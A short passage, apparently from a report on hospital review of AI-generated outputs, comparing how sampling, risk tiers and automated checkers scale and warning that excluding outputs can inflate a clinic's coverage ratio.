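The remedies also differ in how much review they require as use grows. If a hospital doubles its AI outputs, a random sample of fixed size takes no longer to check. Risk tiers or an automated checker reduce the review load, but it still doubles unless the share of flagged outputs falls. Protected time for review would also have to double. A hospital that expects rapid growth will therefore probably need to review all of its most dangerous outputs and a sample of the rest.

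Any remedy that lowers V can also make the coverage ratio look better than it should. If the ten-physician clinic declared a random half of its drafts low-risk and stopped counting them in its review load, its ratio would rise from 0.5 to 1, but its physicians would still read the same number of drafts and miss the same six errors a day. A hospital that reports its coverage ratio should therefore also report how many outputs it excluded and how many errors it found in a sample of them.
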